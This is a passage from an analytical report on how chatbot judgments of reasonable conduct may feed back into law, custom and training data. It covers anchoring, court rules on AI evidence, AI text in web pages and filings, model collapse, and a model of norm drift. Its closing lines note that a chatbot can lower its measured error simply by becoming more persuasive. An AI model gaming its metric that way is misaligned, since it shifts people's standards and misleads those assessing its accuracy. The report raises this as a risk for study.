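Newsom printed his questions and the chatbots' answers in an appendix, so readers can check what he asked. But neither they nor Newsom can easily tell how much the answers influenced him. People's estimates tend to drift toward a number they have just seen, even an irrelevant one, a tendency psychologists call anchoring.

Judges' damage awards can also be influenced by a number meant for another purpose. In *Inside the Judicial Mind* (2001), Chris Guthrie, Jeffrey Rachlinski and Andrew Wistrich asked federal magistrate judges how much they would award a seriously injured plaintiff. Some of the judges first had to rule on a meritless request to dismiss the case because the damages were supposedly below $75,000, the minimum for a federal court to hear that kind of lawsuit. Those judges awarded $882,000 on average, 29% less than the $1,249,000 average among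 judges who saw no such request.

A chatbot's estimate deserves more attention than a meritless request, so it would be surprising if it had no effect. But the best evidence from a real court suggests that judges can disregard a computed assessment. *Experimental Evaluation of Algorithm-Assisted Human Decision-Making* (2023), by Kosuke Imai and colleagues, analyzes a randomized trial in Dane County, Wisconsin, where judges received a computed assessment of the risk of releasing an arrested person before trial in some cases but not others. The assessments made little overall difference to the judges' decisions.

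The two results are compatible if anchoring is strongest when a judge has no settled view. Someone who makes release decisions every day has established habits, whereas the magistrate judges had to produce a dollar figure from an invented story. Judges may be most likely to consult a chatbot when they are stuck, as Newsom was. Neither experiment used a chatbot's judgment about reasonableness, so the size of the effect in those cases is unknown.

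### What courts and arbitrators had adopted by late 2026

Courts were still deciding on what terms to use AI. In November 2026 the Illinois Supreme Court (2026) announced an eighteen-member standing committee to develop safeguards and study how AI could streamline court work. The District of Columbia's courts had set up a task force in 2024. One reason for their interest, according to Howard, is that his appeals court has had nine judgeships for about fifty-five years, while some of the courts and agencies it reviews have grown to more than a hundred judges each.

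Official caution about AI does not reliably show how much courts use it. In October 2025 two federal trial judges told Senator Charles Grassley that their staff members had used AI tools to prepare error-filled orders, which the judges had since withdrawn. The errors revealed the AI use in those cases, but readers would have no such clue if a sound draft contained a model's view of reasonable care. Such drafts can also be used to train later models.

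Some early reports of robot judges were exaggerated. Crootof opened her 2019 article with an Estonian project to let AI decide contract claims of up to €7,000, subject to appeal to a human. Estonia's justice ministry later denied that it was developing an AI judge.

In November 2025 the American Arbitration Association launched an AI arbitrator for construction disputes argued entirely in writing, with a human arbitrator reviewing the result. The association developed it partly from past construction awards, so it may well reproduce earlier arbitrators' ideas of, for example, a reasonable delay. Any such tendency would be difficult to detect because arbitration awards are usually private and hard to appeal. Awards also don't bind later courts, so they would affect the law mainly through builders who plan around the awards they expect.

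### Codified justice and technological-legal lock-in

In *Developing Artificially Intelligent Justice* (2019), which Crootof discusses, Richard Re and Alicia Solow-Niederman worry that AI will change what people want from courts. They distinguish codified justice, which emphasizes standardization, from equitable justice, which allows discretion and mercy. Because AI is fast, cheap and consistent, they expect it to appeal first to people who already prefer codified justice. As people get used to AI, they will expect consistency from human judges too, which will make further automation easier to accept. Companies that sell the systems also have a reason to advertise human bias. Eventually, being a judge may become less appealing and attract people less inclined to use discretion.

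An experiment with OpenAI's GPT-4o supports part of this argument. In *Judge AI* (2025), Eric Posner and Shivam Saran gave the model an invented war-crimes appeal that other researchers had given to 31 federal judges. The human judges responded to how sympathetic the defendant was, but not to precedent. GPT-4o did the reverse, even when instructed to judge more like a person. Newer models may behave differently, and judges are officially supposed to follow precedent. But if judges consulted such a model, its advice would pull them toward codified justice.

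Crootof extends the argument from values to the content of the law. She argues that the common law changes because judges have new experiences, absorb new norms, retire and die. Technological-legal lock-in occurs when courts put rules and procedures into software that doesn't change in the same way. The software is hard to replace because officials grow used to it, interest groups defend it, and a new system costs money. People are also less likely to notice a default setting than an amended statute.

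Even a simple law leaves the programmer a lot to decide. In an experiment that Crootof describes, groups of programmers automated the enforcement of New York speed limits. Programs written to follow the letter of the law issued an average of 498 tickets, while those written to follow its intent issued 1.5 for the same driving. The first group's standard deviation was 453, so programmers given the same instructions also disagreed widely. Drivers would soon experience whichever version a city installed as the speed limit.

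Crootof argues that letting judges override the software may not keep its advice current, because designers intend overrides for unusual cases, while a change in social norms makes the software wrong about ordinary ones. Suppose the software advises judges that landlords who gave 12 hours' notice acted reasonably. A judge may notice when this is unfair to a tenant with a newborn. But if most tenants gradually come to expect 24 hours, every recommendation becomes a little outdated and none stands out. Judges who rely on the software may also get out of practice, or face more criticism for rejecting its advice than for following it.

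Crootof wrote before modern chatbots, and parts of her argument are out of date. She considered AI too brittle to handle unusual circumstances, but current models can discuss them in detail. She also feared that courts wouldn't pay to retrain their systems. Developers now replace popular chatbots frequently, so the models still lag behind current norms, but by less. Her argument applies better to software that a court buys and builds into its procedures than to a chatbot that a judge occasionally consults.

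She also acknowledges that lock-in can be good. Societies write constitutions so that some protections will survive changes in public opinion, and a system that preserved strong privacy expectations might be useful if people were slowly getting used to surveillance. She objects that companies often choose what to lock in, and that even an elected legislature would bind its successors by making the choice.

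### Precedent, appeals and eccentric judges

Crootof concedes that the common law is already conservative and argues that AI would make it more so. How much more depends on the question. Where a binding precedent exists, a model that recommends following it adds little. But juries decide reasonable care case by case, and new jurors bring current attitudes with them. Model advice to jurors, or to a judge or arbitrator deciding in their place, would slow a part of the law that has always changed fairly quickly. Still, a single precedent can freeze a standard far more firmly than a model can, because trial judges have to obey higher courts and don't have to obey a chatbot.

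Appeals correct isolated mistakes better than shared ones. An appeals court is more likely to notice a problem when trial judges disagree, and they may not disagree if they have all consulted similar models. The appeals judges might consult those models too. Someone also has to appeal, which won't happen if the case has settled.

Legislation is more powerful. If a state required 48 hours' notice before a landlord's visit, the law would change immediately, whatever the models recommended, and later models would learn the new number. But legislators have to notice the problem first, and they are unlikely to pass a statute for every question about floor checks. So legislation can probably prevent lasting lock-in on a few prominent issues, but not the slow drift of many minor standards.

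The argument that model advice could expose idiosyncratic judges is strong. Crootof mentions a study by Ozkan Eren and Naci Mocan, which found that Louisiana juvenile court judges imposed longer sentences in the week after Louisiana State University's football team unexpectedly lost. That kind of diversity is not worth preserving, and a model that gave the same recommendation regardless of the football results would help officials spot it.

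But a judge can also be unusual because he is ahead of other judges, and Learned Hand would have looked like an outlier in the tugboat case. A court could treat a departure from the model's answer as a reason to ask for an explanation rather than as evidence of error. Hand gave reasons that other judges could assess, whereas no judge could defend a longer sentence by citing a football score. This would work only if explanations remained easy to give. If judges had to justify every departure at length but could follow the model without comment, many busy judges would follow it.

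### Disclosure, challenge and proposed Rule 707

When a party offers a chatbot's answer in court, the other side needs advance notice and a way to challenge it. American evidence law mostly provides both when an expert witness relies on AI. Rule 702 of the Federal Rules of Evidence requires the expert's methods to be reliable, and the other side can question the expert under oath.

In an abstract reproduced in Solum's *Bellin on Evidence Law's AI Problem* (2026), the evidence scholar Jeffrey Bellin argues that no rule squarely prevents an ordinary witness, such as a police officer, from testifying that ChatGPT concluded the defendant was guilty. An injured customer might similarly try to testify that ChatGPT had called a store's hourly floor checks unreasonable. Bellin looks to the rule against hearsay to keep such testimony out. But the federal committee that drafts evidence rules thinks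 the hearsay rule probably doesn't apply, because the rule's remedy is cross-examination and nobody can cross-examine a machine.

The committee instead proposed a new Rule 707. Furman (2026), the judge who chairs it, sets out the latest draft in *Report of the Advisory Committee on Evidence Rules*. It covers AI output that a party offers without an expert but that would count as expert testimony if a person gave it. The party would have to:

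- show that the output would help the judge or jury, rests on sufficient data, and comes from reliable methods reliably applied to the case;
- ordinarily provide an expert to explain how the system produced it, although a judge could accept other proof, such as convincing validation tests, in exceptional circumstances;
- give the other side reasonable notice.

The accompanying note directs judges to consider whether the training data represent the people involved in the case, whether others can reproduce the output, and whether independent evaluators have tested the system. A chatbot's claim that most stores check their floors every thirty minutes would be hard to defend under these criteria. The customer's lawyer would need evidence that the model's training text reflects what stores do and not just what safety guides advise.

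If the judge admitted the answer, the opponent could point out contradictory replies or offer contrary evidence, but couldn't cross-examine the model. The committee suggests that judges tell jurors not to assume that a machine's output is reliable. Such an instruction may not help much, since experiments with warnings have had mixed results.

Rule 707 is not in force. In May 2025 the committee voted 8–1 to publish the original version for comment, with the Department of Justice dissenting, according to Proskauer's *Machine-Generated Evidence Challenges the Federal Rules*. Some commenters saw no problem to solve yet, while the American Civil Liberties Union and others replied that parties were already offering AI evidence without experts, especially in criminal cases. In May 2026 the committee revised the text but declined to advance it, preferring to consult technical experts in the fall.

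Bloomberg Law's *Proposed FRE 707 Stalls* (2026) estimated that no version of the rule could take effect for more than three years. The experts' symposium scheduled for October was to consider whether the rule was necessary, according to Lawyers for Civil Justice's *Suggested Topics and Questions for Consideration by the Advisory Committee*. Law360's *Judiciary Stuck In AI Rulemaking Rut As Attys, Judges Protest* described officials as "inching toward mothballing" the project.

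Even if adopted, the rule would affect only a small part of the loop. It wouldn't apply to settlements, leases or staff manuals. It also wouldn't cover a judge who asks a chatbot what a word means, because that is a question of law, not evidence. Newsom's appendix is a reasonable model for such cases, but the parties would benefit more if judges disclosed their chatbot queries before ruling. Snell's lawyers could then have asked the same chatbots about playground equipment, and the insurer's lawyers could have tried different wording.

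Lawyers can also challenge a model judgment after it has become custom. Courts give weight to custom partly because many businesses seem to have reached the same conclusion separately. If forty grocery stores check their floors every thirty minutes because they all asked the same chatbot, their agreement is much weaker evidence than forty independent decisions. A store that checks hourly could use existing discovery procedures to ask its competitors where they got the figure. Their managers may not remember, so the answer will often depend on whether anyone kept a record.

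## How model judgments return as training data

Suppose a store manager takes a chatbot's advice to check the floors every thirty minutes, puts that interval in the staff manual, and posts the manual online. A developer collects the manual along with millions of other pages to train the next model, and can't tell that the interval came from an earlier model. The manual becomes one more example in the training data of how often stores check their floors.

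Kolt, Shur-Ofry and Cohen (2025), in *Lessons from complexity theory for AI governance*, warn that errors and biases could compound in this way from one generation of models to the next. One of their examples is a bias against consumers in models that do legal work. Model judgments reach later models most visibly through published text, but also through the people and models that rate answers during post-training and through text that developers generate for training.

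### AI-written text on the web

In *The uneven rise of AI-generated web content*, Visokay, Pan and colleagues (2026) give the best estimate of how much web text comes from AI. They sampled 5.1 million pages from Common Crawl, an open archive of the public web that supplies much of the text developers train on. In August 2026, about 24% of pages contained text that AI had written or edited, up from almost none before 2022. Among English-only pages, the share was 33%. The overall share grew by 4.6 percentage points a year between early 2023 and early 2025, and by 8.1 points a year after that.

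These figures cover old and new pages together, so the share among new pages must be higher. If a third of all pages were replaced each year, 40% of the new ones would have to contain AI text for the overall share to rise from 16% to 24%. The marketing firm Graphite, which looked only at newly published English-language articles, estimated in 2025 that AI had written about half of them. Visokay and colleagues report that Graphite's figure then stayed roughly level through early 2026. Newspapers use less AI. Visokay and colleagues cite an audit that detected it in about 9% of 186,000 American newspaper articles from the summer of 2025, mostly at small local papers.

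AI text is also spread unevenly:

| Pages in August 2026 | Share with AI-written or AI-edited text |
|---|---|
| Sites that other sites link to least | 27.5% |
| Sites that other sites link to most | 11.6% |
| .com addresses | 29.5% |
| .org addresses | 14.6% |
| .edu addresses | 6.1% |
| .gov addresses | 5.8% |

The least-linked sites belong mostly to small businesses, local organizations and private individuals. Examples from the two lowest tiers include a dog-walking service in Louisville and a pizza restaurant. The practices of businesses like these form the custom that a jury considers in a slip-and-fall case, whereas government sites publish the statutes. AI text is therefore most common in the part of the web that most closely records ordinary practice. But developers filter and weight what they collect, so a quarter of the web's pages need not become a quarter of the training data.

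AI text does not always express a model's judgment. If a landlord writes a notice policy and asks a chatbot to fix the grammar, the page counts as AI-edited, though the policy is the landlord's own. Conversely, if a manager asks a chatbot how often to check the floor and types its answer, "every thirty minutes," by hand, no detector would flag the text. The share of AI text therefore roughly indicates how much model output is in circulation, but it is a poor measure of how many judgments began with a model.

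### AI-written text in court records

Shah and Levy (2026), in *Access to Justice in the Age of AI*, ran a commercial detector on 1,600 federal complaints, the documents that open civil lawsuits. It flagged one of the 800 filed before 2023. The flagged share rose to 1.0% in 2023, 3.5% in 2024, 10.5% in 2025 and 18.0% in early 2026, according to The Decoder's *The AI justice gap solution*. The sample had only 200 complaints from each year, according to MLex's *AI Drives Spike In Pro Se Filings But Not Courtroom Success*, so the 2026 figure could easily be off by five points in either direction.

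In *The New Pro Se*, Cohen-Sasson (2026) studied complaints that people without lawyers had drafted freely instead of filling in a court's form. The study covered two large categories of federal cases, one of them civil rights. After allowing for the rate among older complaints, Cohen-Sasson found an AI-like style in 13.9% of complaints filed since ChatGPT's release.

The share may be higher in state courts. Stanford HAI's *AI Might Be Flooding State Court Houses* reports signs of AI drafting in more than a third of the 2026 complaints that researchers examined from Santa Clara County, California. KQED's *AI Is Drafting More Bay Area Lawsuits, Especially for People Without Lawyers* (2026) reports that this figure excludes debt collection cases.

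All these estimates depend on a detector's error rates. Let p be the true share of AI texts, s the fraction of them that the detector catches, and q the fraction of human texts that it wrongly flags. The share it flags is

f = s × p + q × (1 − p).

Suppose a detector catches 80% of AI texts and flags 20% of a collection. If it wrongly flags 1% of human texts, about 24% of the collection is AI-written. If it wrongly flags 10%, the share is about 14%. Researchers can estimate the false-positive rate by running the detector on text written before ChatGPT, as Shah and Levy did. Estimating the share of AI texts the detector catches is harder, because it requires texts known to come from AI that resemble the ones under study.

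The Stanford researchers found such texts in filings that cite invented cases, a nearly certain sign of AI. They needed these texts because one detector flagged anywhere from 10% to 98% of the same Santa Clara complaints, depending on its settings. *Government AI Use as a Monitoring Primitive* (2026) notes that paraphrasing or translating a text can hide its origin, and that detectors can wrongly flag some groups of writers more than others. Several studies using different methods found the upward trend in court filings, so it is much more certain than any single percentage.

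Most complaints have little legal authority. Cohen-Sasson found that courts dismissed 61.1% of the AI-flagged complaints, compared with 53.6% of the others. A developer who collects court records in bulk may still include in the training data a dismissed complaint that calls hourly floor checks unreasonable.

Judges' opinions matter more, but there is less evidence about them. In a late 2025 survey of federal judges, more than 60% of those who replied had used an AI tool in their work. Only 112 of the 502 judges in the sample replied, according to LawNext's *Survey finds majority of federal judges have used AI in their work* (2026), and they may not be typical. Law360's *Majority Of Federal Judges Using AI For Work, Study Says* reports that 17% used AI weekly and 5% daily, and that about one in three allowed or encouraged people in their chambers to use it. These figures don't measure how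 often published opinions contain reasoning drafted by AI.

Some judicial opinions quote models openly. *Generative Gap Filling* (2026) gives the example of *Ross*, the case of the dog in the hot car. A model trained on that opinion learns what an earlier model treated as common knowledge, and it learns this from a document that developers have good reason to consider reliable. But because the judges named their source, a developer could at least find those passages and leave them out of the training data.

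### Ratings and generated examples

During post-training, developers often pay people to compare a model's answers and pick the better one. Kolt and colleagues cite evidence that some of these raters pass the work to an AI, and that using AI influences the judgments of other raters. Suppose a rater thinks a landlord should give 18 hours' notice, hears 24 from a chatbot, and gives the chatbot's figure a weight of 0.3. The rater now thinks 19.8 hours is right and will tend to favor answers near that figure. Each change is small, but if most raters use the same few chatbots, most of the changes will go in the same direction.

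Models also produce training data by rating answers. In January 2026, Anthropic published a new constitution for its Claude models, which sets out how Claude should act and why. Anthropic uses Claude to write training examples based on the constitution and to rank answers by how well they fit it. The constitution mostly explains aims and reasons, with firm rules for only a few high-stakes cases, so a model that ranks answers by it is applying something like an open-textured standard. The model's reading of that standard then passes directly to its successor through the training data.

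Developers generate other training text on a large scale, and *NeMo Data Designer* (2026) describes a framework for producing it. To make such text more varied, the chipmaker NVIDIA publishes collections of invented people designed to match real-world populations. These widen the range of ages and occupations, but the opinions still come from the same model. When Arbel had models play such characters, the models rated a deceived customer's consent far lower than people had.

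None of this research traces a particular judgment about reasonable conduct from one model into the next. The case that such judgments carry over rests on the amount of model output in training data and on experiments, mostly with small models, in which researchers controlled everything the next model learned from.

### How a rare view disappears

Suppose 2% of people think a grocery store should check its floor every ten minutes. A simple model learns from 100 people's answers and then gives each answer as often as it appeared among those 100. The chance that the sample contains nobody from the 2% is

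0.98¹⁰⁰ ≈ 0.13,

or about 13%. If that happens, the model never answers "every ten minutes". A second model that learns only from the first one's answers can't recover the view, because nothing in its data contains it.

If the view survives the first round, it faces the same risk in every later one. Its share may rise or fall by luck, but once it reaches zero it stays there. With enough rounds, a view that starts at 2% has a 98% chance of vanishing and a 2% chance of becoming the only answer.

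Larger samples make this kind of bad luck very unlikely. With 1,000 answers, the chance of missing the view in the first round is about two in a billion. The risk depends on how many passages address the specific question. Developers train on trillions of words, so a minority view on a popular subject is in little danger from sampling alone, but those words may include only a few hundred passages on how often a small grocery should check its floor.

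A preference for common answers is more dangerous. The odds of the ten-minute view are 1 to 49. If a model exaggerates the majority by squaring those odds, they become 1 to 2,401, and the view's share falls from 2% to 0.04% in one step. A sample of 100 of its answers would then miss the view about 96% of the time. The model may still be able to explain the view when asked, but if it doesn't mention it unprompted, the people who follow its advice won't write about it either.

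### The dispute over model collapse

Researchers call the loss of rare content, and then of quality, model collapse. Ilia Shumailov and colleagues gave the first prominent demonstration in *Nature* in 2024. They fine-tuned a small language model on Wikipedia articles, then fine-tuned each later model on text from the previous one. By the ninth generation, the model responded to a prompt about medieval buildings with a list of jackrabbits with different-colored tails. As *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) summarizes the result, each generation loses a little more of the rare material until the model repeats what is most common. The damage was much smaller when Shumailov and colleagues kept 10% of the original data in every round.

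Matthias Gerstgrasser and colleagues replied the same year in *Is Model Collapse Inevitable?* They objected that developers don't throw away the old data each time. In their experiments, which included language models and image generators, errors kept growing when each generation's output replaced the earlier data, but leveled off when it was added to them. They also proved this for a simple statistical model. If data are replaced, the error grows in proportion to the number of rounds. If data accumulate, each new round does less damage, and the error can never exceed

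1 + 1/4 + 1/9 + 1/16 + … = π²/6 ≈ 1.64

times its original size.

Both results still held in 2026 because they concern different conditions. *The Deterministic Horizon* (2026) proves that collapse is unavoidable when model output fully replaces real data, and finds that keeping even 1% real data changes the outcome. *Reviewing Model Collapse and Countermeasures* (2026) cites a proof that a high enough proportion of real data is critical for stability. How much real data is enough depends partly on how collapse is defined, and *Context Collapse* (2026) lists several of the eight definitions in use. The strictest covers any loss of accuracy compared with training on real data, while another covers only cases where rare material has become underrepresented.

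The definition about rare material is the one that matters for minority views of what is reasonable, and Gerstgrasser's reply is less reassuring under that definition. Suppose developers keep the original 100 answers, including two for "every ten minutes", and add 100 model answers in each of nine rounds. If none of the new answers contains the minority view, it survives, but its share of the data falls from 2% to 0.2%. The change would barely show up in a test of average accuracy, since the model still predicts the majority's answers well.

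Original data are also less useful when the standard changes. Experiments on collapse usually treat the first data set as the truth that later models should match. If the share of people who favor ten-minute checks has since grown from 2% to 20%, the old answers still reflect the 2%. Keeping them helps prevent the loss of views that already existed, but only new human data can add views people have formed since.

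Checking generated data for quality helps when answers can be right or wrong. *Learning from Synthetic Data without Model Collapse in Iterative Instruction Tuning* (2026) describes a method that starts from a verified set, such as human data, and adds only generated examples that a strong labeler has answered. This makes sense for arithmetic, but for floor checks nobody can verify that thirty minutes is correct and forty is wrong, so the labeler would add its own judgment.

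### What frequent new releases change

Developers now release new models every few months and train them on newer text, which helps reduce freezing. How much it helps depends on whose judgments the newer text contains.

Suppose people once thought 24 hours' notice was reasonable and now think 36 is. Half the text on the subject dates from before the change and gives 24. Of the newer passages, half come from people who judged independently and give 36, while the other half repeat an earlier chatbot's 24. The average over all the text is 27 hours, so a model retrained to give the average captures only three of the twelve hours of change. A model that gives the most common answer will still answer 24, because three quarters of the passages give that number.

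The result should be better on subjects people argue about in public. When attitudes to a prominent issue change, people write a lot about it, and their arguments can outweigh repeated chatbot answers. Few people write about notice periods or floor checks unless something goes wrong. New releases are therefore least likely to correct a model on the minor standards that legislators also tend to neglect.

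A model's answer can return much sooner through web search than through retraining. If a landlords' association publishes a guide it wrote with a chatbot, another chatbot can find the guide the next day and cite it as evidence of common practice.

Developers can also change a model's answers even when what people write stays the same. Anthropic's 2026 constitution, which replaced an earlier list of separate principles, was meant to improve how Claude behaves, not to report what the public thinks. Although it doesn't set a notice period for landlords, a model that learns to give more weight to the interests of vulnerable people, for example, might start recommending longer notice even if tenants' expectations hadn't changed. Developers could also correct an outdated answer this way, if they knew it was outdated.

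Frequent releases are good evidence that models will change, but weaker evidence that they will follow the community. A developer can update a model every few months and still choose to leave it behind public opinion on one question and move it ahead on another. The model tends to freeze the standard where it lags behind public opinion and to shift the standard where it moves ahead.

### Keeping independent judgments on record

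Developers could do more to ground a model in independent judgments if they knew when people wrote a text and whether a model influenced it. A date would help them distinguish an old norm from a current one. Writers would have to label any model influence themselves because, as Kolt and colleagues note, AI text remains hard to detect and remove later.

Courts have had a chance to collect such labels. In January 2024 the Fifth Circuit, a federal appeals court, proposed that lawyers and people representing themselves certify either that they had used no generative AI or that a person had checked its text for accuracy. Many commenters called the rule unnecessary because existing rules already require accurate filings, and the court didn't adopt it. Their point about accuracy was reasonable, but certification would also have created a public record of which filings AI had helped to write. In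 February 2026 the same court had to work out for itself that AI had drafted much or all of a reply brief.

The most useful label would identify the source of a judgment, which matters more here than who worded it. A staff manual could state that the thirty-minute interval came from a chatbot, or that the store chose it after reviewing its own accidents. Such a label would also help a court decide how much weight to give the custom.

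Archives preserve what people thought before chatbots. Common Crawl has saved copies of the web since 2008, and Visokay and colleagues used its older copies to estimate how often detectors wrongly flag human text. Researchers could also train one small model on text from 2021 and another on text from 2026, then ask both models the questions about reasonable amounts that Patel and colleagues used. If the newer model's answers were closer to those of existing chatbots, but surveys of people showed no similar shift, that would be fairly direct evidence that model judgments were returning through training. However, developers shouldn't rely too heavily on archives when training a model for general use, because older text would put its answers further behind current norms.

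Human raters are harder to protect from AI influence. Developers can check that raters aren't pasting in chatbot replies, but can't undo the influence of a chatbot the raters used last month. People who rarely use AI would give more independent ratings, but they may differ from everyone else in age, education or outlook, so developers would have to recruit a varied group and correct for the imbalance.

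A regular survey could supply some of what ratings lack. A cheap online sample of 250 people, like those Patel and colleagues used, has only about a 0.6% chance of missing a view that 2% of the public holds. If researchers repeated such a survey every year and published all the answers with their dates, developers could train models to report the whole range of views, including uncommon ones such as wanting the floor checked every ten minutes.

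## When the whole loop homogenizes, freezes or shifts a standard

People adopt part of a chatbot's answer, courts adopt part of what people do, and developers train the next chatbot on a mixture of the results and older text. Whether these partial effects fade or build up depends on how they combine, which a small model of the whole loop can help work out. The model is only an illustration. Nobody has fitted it to data, and it leaves out several things that matter for real standards.

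### An illustrative model

Divide time into rounds, each lasting from one release of a chatbot to the next. In round t, let y(t) be the average independent judgment, m(t) the model judgment, and x(t) the norm, meaning what people actually do and expect. Then

x(t) = (1 − w)y(t) + w m(t),

where w, between 0 and 1, is the weight the community gives the model. (The formula for the mixed account used the same letter for the weight on typical conduct, which is a different quantity.) The community's w includes the model's influence on people who never consult a chatbot but copy those who do, so it can differ from k, the weight one person gives an answer.

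Subtracting m(t) from both sides gives

x(t) − m(t) = (1 − w)[y(t) − m(t)].

The left side is the error researchers find when they compare the model with people already exposed to it. The bracket on the right is the model's error relative to independent judgment. If w is 0.9, a survey shows only a tenth of that error. As people defer to a model more, it looks more accurate even if it hasn't improved.

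Suppose everyone, including the chatbot, starts at 24 hours' notice, and developers never retrain the chatbot. As tenants' lives change over the years, people's independent judgment rises by 10 hours to 34. With w at 0.9, the norm rises by only one hour, to 25. The chatbot is 10 hours out of date, but a survey would show it only one hour off, so nobody would see much reason to replace it.

Now suppose developers refit the model each round to the last round's norm, so that m(t) = x(t − 1), while independent judgment rises by g each round. Let L(t) be the distance by which the norm trails independent judgment. At the start of a round, independent judgment is L(t − 1) + g ahead of the model, and the norm covers only a fraction 1 − w of that distance. So

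L(t) = w[L(t − 1) + g],

which settles at

L = wg/(1 − w).

At w = 0.9, the norm trails by nine rounds' worth of change, or 9g. The measured error is only g, because the norm has moved only g since developers last fitted the model to it. If tenants' expectations rise by 1.2 hours a year and developers release a new model every year, the norm ends up 10.8 hours behind those expectations, while the model's measured error is 1.2 hours.

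The lag builds up gradually, reaching about 7 hours after ten years. Once it stops growing, the norm rises as fast as independent judgment does, only later. Regular retraining therefore delays the norm rather than freezing it, unless *w* is exactly 1. Releasing models twice as often would halve the full lag to 5.4 hours, but only if each new model learned from the latest norm. If the text behind the model's answers is *a* rounds old on average, the lag is *a* times as large. With yearly rounds and five-year-old text, even a weight of 0.3 leaves the norm 2.6 hours behind.

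A biased model can shift a standard that would otherwise have stayed still. Suppose y is constant and each new model recommends b more than the norm it learned from. The norm then settles at a distance of

wb/(1 − w)

from independent judgment. If a chatbot always recommends that employers bar former employees from joining a competitor for one month longer than is usual, the excess settles at one month when w is 0.5 and nine months when w is 0.9. At w = 1, it grows by a month every round without limit. This is close to Gibson's ratchet, with a habit of the model in place of fear of lawsuits. The measured error never exceeds b, however far the norm has moved, and at w = 1 it is zero, because people do exactly what the model recommends.

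A chatbot that repeats a fixed number, by contrast, can't move the norm past that number, no matter how many rounds there are. On immigrant detention, where people's median answer was 10 days and the models' was 90, a weight of 0.3 on the chatbot's answer would move the norm to 34 days at once, and a weight of 0.9 would move it to 82.

If everyone hears the same answer, the model also shrinks the spread between people to 1 − w times its original size. When w is 0.9, five landlords who would have given 12, 18, 24, 30 and 36 hours' notice instead give 22.8, 23.4, 24, 24.6 and 25.2. The average is still 24, so a survey that reported only averages would not show the change.

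| Weight on the model, w | Lag, in rounds of change, or shift, in multiples of the bias | Share of the spread that remains, and of the model's error that a survey detects |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 0.11 | 90% |
| 0.3 | 0.43 | 70% |
| 0.5 | 1 | 50% |
| 0.9 | 9 | 10% |
| 0.99 | 99 | 1% |

The spread shrinks steadily as w rises, but lag and shift stay small until w gets close to 1, then grow very quickly. A loop could therefore make people's judgments noticeably more alike while barely freezing or shifting the standard.

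### How large w might be

In experiments on single decisions, the weight was well below 0.9. Participants in a forecasting task reported in *Strategic Advice in the Age of Personal AI* (2026) gave one kind of AI adviser a weight of 0.65, and gave another kind and a human expert 0.55 each. These estimates are imprecise (the 95% confidence interval around 0.65 runs from 0.42 to 0.79), and a different calculation lowered both 0.55 figures to between 0.4 and 0.45. In *Do People Follow AI Advice?* (2026), participants choosing a pension portfolio mostly moved toward an AI's recommendation but kept considerable weight on their own first choice.

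The weight of AI advice can also be close to zero. Maier, Wong and colleagues (2026), in *People prefer AI to human advice in multi-turn conversations*, had people discuss a real donation with a chatbot, another person, or nobody. Participants rated the chatbot as more trustworthy and convincing than the human adviser, but donations didn't differ between the three groups. This shows that trust in a chatbot is poor evidence of its effect on conduct, though the advice might still have pushed different donors in opposite directions.

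At a weight of 0.55, the norm would trail by 1.2 rounds' worth of change, which hardly amounts to freezing. But these experiments measured people who had just received advice and weren't watching one another. Suppose people give weight k to the model, c to what others are doing, and the rest to their own judgment. Since what others are doing already contains the model's influence, the community's weight on the model works out as

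w = k/(1 − c).

If c is 0.5, a k of 0.3 gives a w of 0.6, and a k of 0.45 gives a w of 0.9. Doctors watch one another closely and courts defer to medical custom, so w could be high in medicine even if each doctor gives a chatbot only moderate weight. Limited use lowers w. If only half the landlords in a town consult a chatbot, the average k is halved, and so is w.

### Assistants that hold people to their own past

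The closest published parallel to the illustrative model is *AI Value Alignment for Evolving Social Norms* (Tomašev, Franklin and Osindero, 2026), from Google DeepMind. It gives each simulated person a personal assistant that learns the person's values and acts on them, which pulls the person back toward those values. The simulated people also learn from a changing environment, which determines which values currently serve them best.

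Let v be the speed at which the environment changes, α the strength of the assistant's pull, λ the speed at which the assistant updates, and q the speed at which people learn from experience. Tomašev and colleagues show that, leaving social influence aside, a person ends up trailing the environment by

v(α + λ)/(λq),

while the assistant trails the person by v/λ. The second distance doesn't contain α. With their usual settings (α and λ both 0.1, q = 0.05), a person trails by 40 steps of change, compared with 20 without an assistant. If α rises to 0.5, the person trails by 120 steps. In both cases the assistant stays 10 steps behind its user, so the user has no sign that anything has got worse.

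Tomašev and colleagues call this a "trust trap", because in their simulations people stop using an assistant that disagrees with them but keep using one that is out of date in the same way they are. After a sudden large change in the environment, a population with weak assistants recovered quickly, while one with strong assistants stayed badly adapted and kept using them. Assistants that updated faster greatly reduced the problem.

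These assistants hold each person to their own past, so they can freeze norms without making people more alike. The simulation also assumes that there is a best set of values and that experience leads people toward it. These assumptions fit floor checks, where managers learn from accidents, better than questions such as how much privacy a tenant deserves.

*How AI Aggregation Affects Knowledge* (Acemoglu, Lin and colleagues, 2026) models people who each start with one noisy clue about a fixed fact and then repeatedly average their neighbors' opinions. An AI system learns from everyone's opinions and reports a summary back to them. If it updates too quickly, it mostly learns opinions that it has already influenced. The paper proves that no range of training weights then reliably improves people's beliefs across different social networks, but that such a range exists when the system updates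 slowly.

The two results differ because nobody in Acemoglu and colleagues' model learns anything new after the start, so the earliest opinions are the most independent. When a standard is changing, the newest independent judgments are the valuable ones, and fast retraining should help as long as some of the new data is independent. Acemoglu and colleagues also found that local systems trained on a particular group or topic improve learning in every environment they considered, and that replacing them with one global system worsens learning on at least one topic. The equivalent local system here would be a grocers' chatbot trained on grocers' own records.

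### Performative prediction

Computer scientists study such loops as performative prediction, meaning prediction that changes what it predicts. *Performative Prediction* (Perdomo, Zrnic and colleagues, 2021) gives the example of a bank that predicts a borrower will probably default and therefore charges a higher interest rate, which makes default more likely. *When Predictions Shape Reality* (Fybish and Susnjak, 2025) describes a case in which a forecast that a patient will die leads doctors to withdraw treatment. The patient then dies, and the hospital counts the forecast as correct.

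Perdomo and colleagues represent the world's response to a model with a distribution map, a function that gives the data that would result from releasing each possible model. A model is performatively stable if it is the best fit to the data its own release produces, so that retraining on that data leaves it unchanged. It is performatively optimal if it has the lowest error when each model is measured on the data its own release would produce.

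A biased coin shows the difference. Suppose a coin comes up heads 70% of the time without a forecast, and a forecast above 50% raises the chance of heads by a fifth of the excess. A forecast of 75% is stable, because it raises the chance to exactly 75%. A forecast of 83% is wrong, because it raises the chance only to about 77%. But its average squared error is slightly lower (0.183 against 0.188), since a more lopsided coin is easier to predict. A developer who cared only about this error would prefer the exaggerated forecast. Likewise, a chatbot in the illustrative model can reduce its measured error just by becoming more persuasive.

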